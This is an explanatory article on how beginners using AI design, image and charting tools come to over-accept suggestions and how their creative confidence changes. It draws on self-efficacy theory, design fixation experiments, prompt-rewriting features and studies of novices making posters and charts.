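# Overreliance on AI Suggestions and Loss of Self-Confidence Among Beginners Using Creative Software

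## Key terms and the kinds of AI help in creative software

Overreliance on AI in creative work means accepting a program's output when it would have been better to reject or change it. Creative software includes programs for making images, designs, music, video, text or code-based art, as well as general chatbots used for the same purposes. Much of this software can now turn a few words into something that looks finished, and people with little training often cannot tell whether the result is good. Researchers in design, psychology and human–computer interaction study how readily these people accept the output, how their confidence in their own ability changes, and what they can do without the program.

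Suppose a woman teaches a weekly dance class for adults who have never danced, and wants a poster for it. She types "poster for my dance class, fun, Tuesday evenings" into a design program. The program returns a complete poster showing a couple in competition dress in mid-lift, with the line "Unleash your passion" in flowing script, all centred on a deep red background. It looks more professional than anything she could make, so she adds the address and prints thirty copies. But it is probably wrong for her class, since the lift may well put off the people she wants to reach.

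A novice is someone with little training in the creative field concerned. A dance expert making a poster can therefore be a novice, even if she uses chatbots all day. AI suggestions are anything the system offers for the user to adopt, such as the poster's picture, line of text and layout. An AI interpretation is the software's way of filling gaps in a request. If she doesn't specify what sort of dancing she means or for whom, the software might assume competition ballroom. The term also covers a program's account of what a user's own work shows or lacks. Ownership refers to whether she feels that the poster is hers.

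### Reliance, confidence and skill

Relying on a tool is not wrong in itself. If the picture had shown ordinary people in trainers, it would have been sensible for her to accept it quickly, and she would have relied on the program just as much. Overreliance depends on how well a particular output suits its purpose, so counting accepted suggestions cannot reveal it.

The dance teacher's confidence is what she now believes about her own ability. Her skill is different, and it shows only when she closes the program and works from a blank sheet. Researchers therefore separate assisted performance, how well someone does with the AI, from unassisted performance, how well the same person does alone. They also separate skill erosion, the loss of an ability someone had, from never acquiring it. The dance teacher has no layout skill to lose, but a trained designer who stopped laying out pages by hand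 might have a good deal. To show erosion, a study must test people before they start using the tool. To show that novices failed to learn a skill, a study needs a comparison group who learned without the tool.

Any of these can happen without the others. The teacher may accept a bad poster from the AI without losing confidence, because she never thought she could design. She may draw her own poster, see a colleague's AI version beside it and conclude that she has no talent, though she didn't use AI and her skill hasn't changed. Or she may make twenty posters with AI in a year, feel accomplished, and still be unable to arrange a title and a picture on her own.

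Research outside AI gives some support for treating belief and performance separately. In *The Influence of Trait and State Creative Self-Efficacy on Creative Behavior* (2024), researchers in China asked 1,539 students how much they believed in their own creativity and had them think of unusual uses for a newspaper and a straw. Belief correlated at only 0.10 with the ratings of their answers, accounting for about one per cent of the differences between students, but at 0.44 with creative achievements the students reported themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers told 84 people, falsely, that a first test had shown their creativity to be high or low. Those told "low" lost confidence, but their originality on the next task did not fall significantly. Those told "high" gained both confidence and originality. An experiment of that size could easily miss a modest drop in performance,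 so it shows only that confidence can fall without an obvious one.

A common worry is that people fall into a cycle in which they rely on the tool, practise less, get worse, doubt themselves and then rely on it more. Each step in this cycle needs its own evidence. Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026), in *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, raise the possibility of such a cycle after studying 35 design students who used ChatGPT, and call for longer studies to test it.

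### Creative self-efficacy and creative self-concept

In *Self-efficacy*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1977) distinguished the belief that an action will bring about a result from the belief that one can carry out the action, and used "self-efficacy" only for the second. The dance teacher may be certain that a good poster would fill her class and also certain that she could never make one. With AI, she may believe that she can get a good poster out of the program, even if she still doubts her own ability. In *Am I Still Creative?*, Faiella, Zielińska and colleagues (2025) surveyed 273 people, who rated their creativity in general well above their creativity when using AI.

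Creative self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can produce creative results. It can be task-specific ("I can come up with a good idea for this poster") or general ("I am good at having ideas"). Beghetto and Karwowski, in *Creative Agency Unbound* (2025), describe the general belief as trait-like and the specific one as a passing state that arises with a particular challenge. Creative self-concept is the broader view of oneself as a creative person, which people build from years of experience and other people's reactions. Creative confidence is the umbrella term for all of these.

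Usage varies in the literature. In *How stable is the creative self-concept?*, Zandi, Karwowski and colleagues (2025) divide the self-concept into self-efficacy and creative personal identity, which is how much being creative matters to a person's sense of who they are. They followed both over seven years and found them relatively stable, though still open to change. One evening with a design program might well shake the teacher's belief about posters, but it is unlikely to alter her view of herself as a creative person. A one-session study that finds no change in self-concept therefore reveals little about the effects of years of use.

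### Where self-efficacy comes from

Bandura named four sources of self-efficacy: a person's own successes and failures (mastery), watching others, persuasion, and bodily and emotional state. His evidence came mostly from treating phobias, not from creative work, but creativity researchers have adopted the scheme, and AI help can affect all four sources.

Mastery is the most dependable source of self-efficacy because the evidence is the person's own performance. Bandura held that success raises self-efficacy more when people credit their skill than when they credit "special external aids", and that the more extensive the aid, the more likely they are to credit it. He also held that people take success with little effort as a sign of ability. So a teacher who makes a poster effortlessly with AI should gain little confidence if she credits the program, but could gain a lot if she credits herself,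 even if she has learned nothing. The theory therefore predicts that the effect of AI help on confidence depends on what people credit for their success. Blame for poor results works the same way and is just as easy to misplace. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) notes that users of image generators are often unsure whether a poor result reflects their own request or the model's limits.

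Bandura favoured a treatment in which therapists gave a great deal of help at the start (demonstrations, graded tasks, doing the feared activity with the patient), then took the help away and had patients continue by themselves. Teachers call this kind of help scaffolding, which is temporary and lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone. An ordinary design program, by contrast, gives a user as much help with their hundredth poster as with their first.

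Watching others is a weaker source of confidence. Phobic patients gained more from seeing someone overcome difficulty through effort than from seeing an expert do the same thing easily. An image generator shows no struggle, but its output may not discourage novices. Reich and Teeny's *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* found that people felt more confident in their own creative ability after seeing work they believed AI had made than after seeing work they credited to a human peer.

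Persuasion covers praise, encouragement and criticism, which a chatbot can produce in any quantity. Bandura thought it had little effect by itself, because confidence that rests on someone's word collapses at the next failure. By contrast, *Building the Creative Self*, a preprint on a questionnaire that 558 adults completed, reports that social persuasion was the strongest single predictor of creative self-concept among the four sources. This conflicts with Bandura's view less than it seems to, because he was asking what changes the behaviour of frightened patients, while the questionnaire recorded how adults rate their past experience and themselves at a single time. Answers about the four sources also overlapped so heavily that one common factor accounted for most of their link with self-concept, which makes any ranking of the sources shaky.

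Bodily and emotional state also affects confidence, because people who feel tense expect to do badly. A program that spares novices the blank page also removes much of the tension, so they may feel more capable. However, Bandura warned that patients who had been talked out of a fear of heights would feel it again at the next high place. By analogy, a novice who is calm while using the program may be as nervous as ever without it.

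### How researchers measure confidence

Researchers measure confidence by asking people about it. The shortest method is a single statement that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Krajcer and colleagues used this method in a design course. Before the task, students rated their confidence that they could find a creative way to solve their design challenge, and after each round of work they rated the statement "I am confident I came up with creative ideas". The researchers chose such short measures to limit the burden on the class, and describe them as rough indicators. Validated scales use several statements and average the answers. The Chinese study of 1,539 students used six, including "I believe I can handle tasks requiring creative thinking", and reported an internal consistency of 0.89, where 1 would mean that the answers to all six rise and fall together.

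With one statement there is no such figure, so nobody can tell a real change from a careless answer. The scale is also coarse, so someone wavering between 3 and 4 can move a full point without changing their mind.

A worse problem for research on AI is that researchers cannot tell from one rating which belief a person had in mind. The wording in the design course changed from what students *could* do to what they *had done*. After a session with ChatGPT, a student who agrees that she "came up with creative ideas" may be rating herself, the chatbot's contribution or both. Bandura made the same complaint about his own field in 1977, because overall ratings mixed a patient's sense of mastery with hope and faith in the therapist. He wanted researchers to measure how difficult a task people thought they could manage, how far the belief extended to other tasks, and how well it survived a setback.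 Researchers could ask the dance teacher whether she could make a poster with no template, whether she could also make a leaflet, and whether she would try again after someone laughed at her work.

Single items are still useful because they take seconds to answer, so researchers can repeat them during a task to catch quick shifts in task-specific confidence. The Chinese team used one alongside its longer scale for this reason.

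Longer scales deal with the noise but not with other problems. Snyder, Sowden and colleagues (2019), in *The creative self*, gave 826 students in the United States and Britain separate questionnaires on self-efficacy, identity and how creative they considered themselves. The answers grouped by field (art, performance, school work, science) much more than by questionnaire. Students who thought well of themselves in art did so on all three questionnaires. A study of novice illustrators should therefore ask about illustration. Because respondents barely distinguish self-efficacy from identity, a claim that a tool harms self-efficacy but not identity needs strong evidence.

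### Four kinds of AI help

Researchers classify AI help in several ways. *Artly* (2026) lists one-shot generation, co-creation and ideation as the most common creative uses, and reports that feedback on the user's own work is much less studied. *FeedQUAC* (2025) uses an older division of creative work into planning, drafting and reviewing, and finds few AI tools that give designers feedback throughout. For questions of judgement and skill, sorting by what the user still has to do is more useful. This gives four kinds of help, all of which a single program may provide in one short session: generating a piece, offering alternatives, critiquing the user's work, and carrying out edits.

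When the software generates a piece, as it did for the dance teacher, the user writes the request and judges the result. Training matters most in the judging, and a novice may not have the vocabulary to ask for anything better. Some designers make users think before they can accept the output, for example by having them first write down what they want. Researchers call this cognitive forcing.

Offering alternatives leaves more to the user. The program might show eight layouts or a dozen headlines, and the teacher chooses, combines and develops them. *AI-Instruments* (2025) describes a similar process in ordinary design practice, where designers explore many options quickly, reflect on them by sketching and building, and continue with the most promising. Peng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation*, built six prototypes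 to explore help at this early stage and took them to workshops with 13 novice artists. AI can also start from the user's own work. *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?* (2025) mentions a system that takes a person's drawing and produces similar-looking sketches of a different kind of object, so that the person sees new possibilities in the original. However, eight layouts that all centre a couple in mid-lift give the teacher only one idea. The risk with examples is design fixation, which means staying close to one that has been seen and so exploring fewer alternatives.

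With critique, the user makes the piece and the program comments on it. *PosterMate* (2025) describes AI personas that draw on a marketing document and respond to a poster inside the design canvas as members of its audience might. For the dance class, a persona of a nervous fifty-year-old could object to the lift before anyone printed the poster. The teacher would still have to decide whether the objection was fair and what to put there instead. If she then reworked the picture and asked again, she would be close to deliberate practice, which is repeated work on a specific weakness with feedback.

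The closer a design tool's feedback comes to a finished solution, the less the novice has to do herself. *VizCrit* (2026), a study with 36 novices, used a tool that could give feedback as textbook principles, as a pointer to the flaw, or as a proposed solution. A novice who reads about visual hierarchy has to find and fix the fault in her own poster, while one who receives a solution mostly has to accept or reject it, as she would if the software had generated the whole poster.

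Finally, the software can carry out edits. The user decides that the title should be larger or the background plainer, and the program makes the change. Writing tools such as Wordcraft, another of the examples in *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?*, fill in a gap, elaborate a chosen passage or rewrite it on request. The user hands over only the execution if the instruction is specific, such as "Make the title twice as large", but a request like "Make it look better" hands over the judgement as well. Even specific instructions give a novice less practice at doing the work by hand, so after a year of such edits she could have better judgement and still not know how to set a line of type.

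## How AI fills in what a beginner leaves unsaid

Suppose the dance teacher tries again and types only "a happy poster". Her prompt specifies the format and the mood, but not what the picture shows, who is in it, how old they are, where the title goes, which colours and typeface to use, or the shape of the sheet. A human designer would probably ring her to ask about these details. An image generator returns a picture even from a prompt this vague, so all of these details are filled in before she sees anything, and she has chosen almost none of them.

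### From request to finished picture

Many products begin by rewriting the user's request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers that its main language model automatically revises a prompt before passing it to the image model. In its example, the original request is for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, though the request could equally mean that the cat wears it, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" in a "warm, heartwarming style". Developers can retrieve the revised wording, but whether users see it depends on the application.

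The image generator Ideogram has a similar feature called Magic Prompt. According to Ideogram's *Image Settings*, it is on by default, and users who want the model to follow their exact words have to turn it off. Magic Prompt expanded "Photo of cupcake and strawberries" into a longer prompt with frosting, sprinkles and a rustic, sunlit background. Ideogram's *Using Magic Prompt* explains that the more basic the prompt, the more the feature adds. Adobe's *Enhance prompts to generate images*, updated in June 2026, describes an option in its Firefly generator that users can turn on to have their prompts refined "in the background".

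Developers have a reasonable case for filling in missing details. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an image model, gives the example of a user who writes "add a title" without supplying one, so the software has to make up the wording. The report also holds that a good rewriter should never do worse than leaving the prompt alone, though this can be hard to judge. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) instructs a rewriting model to keep every object, count, relationship and style in the original prompt, and an evaluator then compares the image with that prompt. This protects a user who wrote a detailed request, but it does little for one who wrote "a happy poster", because almost any cheerful poster would pass. The same paper builds the prompt enhancement into the part of the image model that processes text, so there is no rewritten prompt for a user to inspect.

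The image model fills in whatever the rewriter leaves open with patterns from its training pictures. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case, the "default images" that the generator Midjourney returns nearly unchanged for many unrelated prompts. For example, "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, may produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. When the words give the model little guidance, it falls back on generic or frequent visual patterns. The researchers grouped more than 750,000 Midjourney images by visual similarity and kept the groups whose prompts had little in common. They found consistent default images among the results of prompts that ordinary users had written.

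Most users will probably never see a failure as obvious as a woman with a cloud for a face, because familiar words pull the picture towards their most common depictions. "Happy" and "poster" are both very familiar, so the dance teacher would more likely get the most popular picture of happiness, which is harder to recognize as a failure.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, found limited variety in 96 office-chair designs that ten design students and young practitioners made with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Midjourney. The researchers compared these designs with 105 chairs from the Red Dot design contest. They attribute the sameness partly to the models' training data and architecture, and partly to the difficulty of writing a good prompt. The study calls its participants novices, but half of them had five or six years of design experience. If they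 struggled with prompts, a complete beginner can expect to struggle more.

### Why beginners are the most exposed

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to describe the subject, composition, style and constraints, then refine one thing at a time and inspect the result. This is sound advice for someone who knows what composition is. The dance teacher may feel that her poster is "a bit much", while a designer would say that the title competes with the figures and that the red is too heavy for the script, and could type either remark as an instruction. Someone who finds a generated song too gloomy has the same trouble as the teacher if they don't know that the song is in a minor key.

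A vague correction leaves gaps, just as a vague request does. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a street scene to feel "more lively". The model may brighten the colours, and the user realises only then that they meant something else. Or it may change the time of day, which seems roughly right, so the user accepts it and never considers adding people to the street.

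The models also misinterpret plain words, so a better vocabulary would not remove the problem. In workshops Peng and colleagues held with novice artists, one participant asked for "pink pastel" and got neon or dark tones. Another asked for a simpler version of a picture and got what looked like a pencil-sketch filter. In interviews before the workshops, an artist wanted to choose references by ticking pictures instead of typing, because "sometimes words mean different things for other people".

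Beginners are also less likely to reject what the AI produces. Simonen and colleagues suggest that people with loose requirements may accept an attractive default image, and may even see a connection to their words that isn't there. They infer this from earlier research on how people judge attractive things. The explanation fits the dance teacher, who had only "happy" to check the poster against and so had little reason to reject an attractive one.

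### When the picture comes before the idea

Someone who draws by hand usually starts with at least a vague idea and finds out what is wrong with it by trying to draw it. An image generator supplies a picture before the beginner has worked out the idea. One of the 13 novice artists whom Peng and colleagues interviewed had imagined a character with "a much rounder face" before seeing a generated version of her. The generated face changed the artist's mental picture, and the artist said, "I'm sad that I didn't articulate that myself first."

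This is one artist's recollection, and most of the other interviewees could not have had the same experience, since only three of the 13 named an AI tool they used. But the artist could at least tell that something had changed. A beginner who types "a happy poster" with no picture in mind has nothing to compare the result with, and may assume the first image is what they wanted all along.

Ordinary pictures can also influence beginners before they form their own ideas. Another interviewee found it hard to draw from imagination and looked for images to work from on Pinterest, a site where people collect them. So it matters whether a generated image narrows people's ideas more than an ordinary example does.

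### Experiments on design fixation

Research on this began well before image generators. In four experiments, Jansson and Smith (1991) gave some designers a problem with an example solution and others the problem alone. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those who had seen the example produced designs that resembled it more. In a later experiment in the series, their designs were also less flexible and less original. The researchers called this design fixation.

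Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues adapted the method in May 2023 for *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024). Sixty people, mostly students with some experience of visual design, had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example, a small robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty worked without aid, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use Midjourney V4. Two raters who did not know the aim of the study counted how many of the robot's features each sketch repeated.

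In the researchers' statistical model of these counts, a typical sketch repeated between three and four of the 14 features when people had no aid, and nearly five when they had Midjourney. The evidence for an increase was very strong. But the result for image search was almost the same, at between four and five features, and the estimates for the two tools overlap heavily. The experiment shows most clearly that looking at pictures related to the brief keeps people close to the example. It gives little reason to think that generated pictures are much worse than found ones.

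The other results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people with AI had fewer ideas, less variety and lower originality than people with no aid. But the estimated chance that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches was 76 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for image search. Originality fell from about 0.86 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, an effect the researchers call negligible.

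The prompts help to explain the fixation. People wrote 117 prompts, averaging 3.5 words, and 44 per cent contained a word copied from the brief. More than half contained "robot", "chatbot" or the slip "chatbox". As a result, 44 per cent of the images showed humanoid robots much like the example. When a set of images contained more of the example's features, the next sketch tended to contain more of them too (a correlation of 0.56). One participant said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak". When people left their requests underspecified, the AI returned a polished version of their first association.

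Some participants avoided copying the robot but copied the AI's images instead. One typed "goddess", drew a woman's face from the results, and drew two more like it. The researchers call this fixation displacement. These sketches score low on fixation because they share few features with the robot, so the score doesn't measure copying from the AI's images. Another participant, by contrast, began with "dragon", moved through several unrelated ideas including an Einstein robot, and ended with an abstract design.

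People may not notice this narrowing. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) cites a study in which people rated AI images as more inspiring, enjoyable and useful than image search. This doesn't contradict the avatar experiment, because people can feel inspired without coming up with a wide range of ideas.

In their newer experiment, Wen, Phung and colleagues had 24 people without formal design training, nearly all from computing, make posters on themes such as spending less time on phones. Each person used ChatGPT in one session and a system called HAICo in another, and could submit as many posters as they thought ready to print. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same OpenAI image models, but HAICo shows a grid of ideas from distant fields, such as mythology or internet culture, before making any image. People explored an average of 2.9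 distinct ideas with HAICo and 2.0 with ChatGPT. Raters scored the HAICo posters higher for novelty, at 3.2 against 2.4 out of 5, but there was no clear difference in their scores for how well the posters promoted their message.

Four of the five raters had also taken part in the study, though they did not know which system had produced each poster. The study had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much fixation ChatGPT caused. The two systems also differed in several ways, including how people refined an image. Still, the study is decent evidence that a full picture is a poor first response to a vague request. HAICo's remedy has a drawback, because the ideas in the grid also come from the system. Two participants felt that they were curating its ideas more than having their own, while two others felt more in control than with ChatGPT.

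Staying close to an example can help a beginner. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a trade-off in online design contests, where entrants who can see the leading submissions produce work that is better on average but much less original. The dance teacher's poster has to suit her class but doesn't have to be original, so following a good example might get her there faster than thinking for herself. Following an example does harm when it is wrong for her purpose and she can't tell.

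### Asking instead of guessing

Software could ask users what they mean, as participants in Peng and colleagues' workshop wanted. One said that "change shirt to hoodie" might mean replacing the garment, adding a graphic, recolouring it or adjusting the fit, and that a tool should find out which. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) describes an interface that lists possible interpretations of a prompt, so that the user can accept and edit one before generating anything.

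*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks users what they want and offers pictures as answers, so they don't have to find the words. For example, a user who types "an app icon for hiking" sees the question "What should be the main visual element?" above images of mountains, boots, backpacks and trails, and clicks one. The system adds the answer to a list of requirements that the user can edit, then asks another question. When the user is ready, a language model turns the list into a detailed prompt.

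To choose each question, the system estimates how much the answer would help:

gain = −α × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the user wants option i, and α is how strongly that feature affects whether the picture matches the user's intention. The sum measures uncertainty. If four options are equally likely, it is 2 bits. If the model puts 97 per cent on one option and 1 per cent on each of the others, it is about 0.24 bits, and the user will probably never see the question. That saves most people time. But the probabilities come from the same sort of common patterns that an ordinary generator uses to fill gaps. If the model puts nearly all the probability on a glamorous young couple for a dance poster, the teacher won't get a question about who comes to her class.

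The researchers recruited 128 people online and had half of them use this system and half write and revise prompts by hand, for up to 15 minutes. Participants chose their own idea within one of eight tasks, such as a poster, a logo or a dream interior. Afterwards they rated how well the system had helped them get what they intended. Ratings averaged 21.8 out of 28 with the questions and 18.2 without, a gain of 19.8 per cent. Workload did not differ significantly, although some people wanted to skip questions or go back. Participants rated 53 per cent of the questions as useful.

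The gain seems largest for people who seldom use image generators. With manual prompting, they averaged 17.6, while people who used generators at least weekly averaged 19.7. With the questions, both groups averaged about 21.8. This comparison was exploratory, and a formal test did not show that the benefit depended on experience. Experience here also means practice with generators, which doesn't indicate whether someone can design.

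A harder problem is that people who rate a picture against an intention that the pictures helped to create will tend to find a good match. One participant began with 21 words about a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed, and after six rounds had a 160-word prompt with pastel murals, pop art and strip lighting under the furniture. Another wrote, "It helped me tease out details I had not thought of." The researchers see this as helping people form an intention, and it may be, but it is also a more gradual version of what the novice artist with the round-faced character complained about. Participants typed their own answers to under 5 per cent of the questions, and 46 of the 64 never typed one. The options may have covered what they wanted, or, as the researchers acknowledge, clicking may have been easier.

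The user study did not compare asking questions with automatic rewriting, but the team had earlier compared them using simulated users. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) stood in for the person, and FLUX.1-schnell made the images. For posters, one measure of similarity to the intended image rose from 0.32 with the raw request to 0.47 with automatic rewriting, 0.55 when a language model picked questions without the formula, and 0.59 with the formula. On a second measure, the simpler questioning scored slightly higher. Posters were only a few of the benchmark's 29 tasks, and a simulated user's goal does not change in response to the images. Even so, asking any question seems to matter more than choosing the ideal one.

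### When one request covers many choices

Current products can automate choices beyond the picture's content. In OpenAI's image tool, the main model can determine when to make an image and whether to start afresh or edit an earlier one. Size, quality and background all have an automatic setting. Ideogram's current models default to "Auto" for the shape of the image, and one older model also sets the style based on the prompt.

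Letting AI fill in the details is riskier when an agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, produces a whole set of work from one sentence. For example, the dance teacher might ask for "publicity for my dance class" and get a poster, a leaflet and a month of social media posts. If the agent made ten independent choices and each had an 80 per cent chance of suiting her, all ten would suit her only about 11 per cent of the time. In practice the choices would depend on one another, which may be worse. If the agent wrongly assumed at the start that she teaches competition ballroom, every piece would reflect that assumption, and the consistency would make it look deliberate.

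Asking about every choice isn't practical either. People in the elicitation study answered about eleven questions each for a single image, and few beginners would answer that many for every leaflet and post. An agent would have to ask its few questions early, about things that affect everything else, such as who comes to the class.

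## Why beginners accept suggestions they cannot judge

No matter how the software fills the gaps, the dance teacher still has to decide whether to print the poster, change it or start again. So far she has printed it. Measuring whether beginners like her accept too many suggestions requires two separate rates.

### Overreliance and underreliance as rates

A suggestion is better or worse relative to what the person would have chosen without it. The overreliance rate is the share of worse suggestions that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of better suggestions that a person rejects.

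In this example, which uses invented numbers, a program makes ten suggestions for a poster, six better than the user's own choice and four worse. A novice and an expert both accept 90 per cent of the better suggestions, but the novice accepts 70 per cent of the worse ones and the expert 10 per cent. The table gives averages over many such sets and adds a user who accepts every suggestion without looking.

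| User | Better ones accepted (of 6) | Worse ones accepted (of 4) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Right decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5.4 | 2.8 | 10% | 70% | 6.6 |
| Expert | 5.4 | 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Accepts everything | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0% | 100% | 6.0 |

The novice and the expert are equally likely to accept a good suggestion, but about a third of the suggestions the novice accepts are bad, compared with about one in fourteen for the expert. The novice does look at the suggestions, but she makes only 0.6 more correct decisions than someone who never looks.

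Accepting nearly everything is still a reasonable policy for someone with poor judgement, because a user who rejected all ten suggestions would be right only four times. If nine of the ten suggestions were better than her own choice, the novice would accept only 0.7 bad ones per set, though her overreliance rate would still be 70 per cent. A better program therefore reduces the harm without improving anyone's judgement. The example also assumes that the same six suggestions are better, and the same four worse, for both users. An expert makes better choices on her own, so more of the suggestions would be worse than hers, and a layout that improves the dance teacher's poster could spoil a designer's.

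Outside creative work, real acceptance rates can be higher than the invented novice's. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people in a study at the Wharton business school accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When AI was available, people almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unasked. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident.

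The AI's advice was always wrong, so a drop in accuracy was expected. But people with AI also said "I don't know" less often, which the wrong advice alone doesn't explain. Paying people for accuracy and penalising mistakes made them more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. This matters for the dance teacher because, before she had the program, not knowing how to make a poster would have stopped her from making one or sent her to someone who could.

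### What counts as worse in creative work

Unlike the tasks in these experiments, designing a poster has no correct answer. Researchers who study creative or open-ended work therefore need another way to judge whether a result is worse, and each way has its own weakness.

Expert ratings are the most common. They work well for faults that matter to any reader, such as a chart axis that starts at 50 and exaggerates a small difference, but less well when a design is meant for a particular audience. A panel of designers might rate the poster with the competition couple highly because it is well made, without learning that it scares away the people the class is for.

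Asking users whether the result fits their intention solves that problem, but people's intentions move towards what they see, as happened with the four-poster bedroom, and users cannot report a fault they cannot see. Some researchers avoid human ratings and have a computer measure how close an image is to a target, which is repeatable but works only where there is a target. Others remove something important from the AI's advice and check whether people add it themselves. This gives the clearest evidence of uncritical acceptance, though only for the fault the researchers planted.

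### Trust in the program and trust in oneself

A beginner who cannot tell whether a suggestion is good can still ask whether she or the program is more likely to be right. Her answer depends on how much she trusts each. She may have only modest trust in a design program and still accept its poster because she trusts her own ability even less.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports an experiment from early 2024 in which 200 people in the United States planned four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Like a poster, an event plan has no single right answer. Before each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in generative AI from 1 to 7. They could then press a button for advice. Everyone who did so saw the same advice, which the researchers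 had generated beforehand with a version of GPT-4. The screen warned that such systems make mistakes, and the most complete plan for each event earned its writer ten dollars.

People asked for advice on 81 per cent of the events, and only 16 of the 200 never asked. One standard deviation more confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, while one standard deviation more self-confidence divided them by about five. People with less confidence in themselves or more in the AI also handed in plans closer to the AI's text. When people had asked for advice, 53 per cent of their plans scored above 0.8 for similarity to the AI's text, on a scale where 1 is a near-perfect match, compared with 5 per cent when they had not.

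The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each piece of advice. The advice still made plans more complete, as those written with it covered 55 per cent of the steps in a model answer, against 27 per cent for those written without it. But the removed step appeared in only 15 per cent of the plans written with advice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. An omission is hard to notice because nothing on the screen is wrong. The dance teacher could similarly fail to notice that a handsome poster didn't say "beginners welcome".

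In the first experiment, people chose whether to ask the AI, so those who asked may have cared less or known less. Later that year, the researchers ran a second experiment with 300 people, randomly assigning about half to receive advice on the second and third events and the rest to work alone. This time the advice left out three steps. People who received it included 18 per cent of these steps, compared with 25 per cent for people who worked alone. The gap was smaller than before, but the advice must have caused it because people were assigned at random. Copying was also less common, with 25 per cent of plans very close to the AI's text, about half the rate among people who had chosen to ask. ChatGPT scored the plans in both experiments, so the exact percentages are a little uncertain.

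After the event, people who had received advice trusted the AI more than people who had not, even though the advice was incomplete. The effect on self-confidence is less clear. The researchers conclude that advice raised it, but their figures support a narrower claim. Average self-confidence was the same in both groups, and advice brought individual levels closer together. People who started out unsure finished slightly surer than similar people who had worked alone, while those who started out sure finished slightly less sure. None of these effects lasted until the fourth event, which everyone planned without help. By then self-confidence had dropped slightly in both groups, by the same amount.

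### Judging by how clear it looks

The event planners were a cross-section of adults, and many had presumably organised a dinner before. By contrast, the 20 participants in *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) had no training or professional experience in data science, visualization or graphic design, and had never used charting tools such as Excel. Each completed three tasks with ChatGPT using data about films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better. Three researchers with experience in chart design then examined all 178 charts.

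The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each, with missing units the most common. The researchers judged 22 of them unusable and 20 more hard to use. Participants nonetheless rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", though the charts in that person's sessions averaged 2.4 flaws. In interviews, eight of the 20 attributed their trust to how clear the charts looked, and seven to how well ChatGPT followed their instructions. Neither shows whether a chart is right, because a truncated axis looks as tidy as a correct one and a program that does exactly what a novice asks will also carry out the novice's mistakes.

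Several participants were sceptical of ChatGPT, and one said it makes both small and large mistakes. Yet across 60 sessions the researchers saw only three attempts to check the data. Participants tended to react when something looked broken. ChatGPT did not identify a problem in any of the 42 poor charts, though it suggested an improvement to 30 of them as an optional extra.

Twelve of the 20 participants copied a suggestion from ChatGPT into their own requests at least once, and three took up a suggestion that the researchers considered bad. These counts are not enough to calculate an overreliance rate, which would require knowing every bad suggestion and whether the participant took it. They also leave out choices that ChatGPT made without presenting them as suggestions. Two participants made nearly identical charts of film budgets and takings over the years, but with opposite trends, because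 ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average for one and the yearly total for the other. Totals can rise simply because studios release more films, so this choice determined what the chart appeared to show.

Taking more control did not help much. In 23 sessions, participants left the decisions about analysis and design to ChatGPT, and in 37 they specified or questioned some of them. The charts from those 37 sessions had slightly more flaws, though the difference could easily be chance, and they included every unusable chart. Eleven of the 16 attempts to reduce clutter failed. One person said that a single adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". Participants could see that something was wrong but did not know what to ask for.

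The figures also depend on the model. When the researchers gave the 60 opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the charts averaged 0.72 and 1.05 flaws, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's opening charts. None of the Gemini or Claude charts was unusable, but Claude sometimes left out data points without saying so. Beginners will probably notice when a chart fails to load but not when data is missing, so as models improve, the remaining errors may be the hardest for them to catch.

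### Whether training helps people choose

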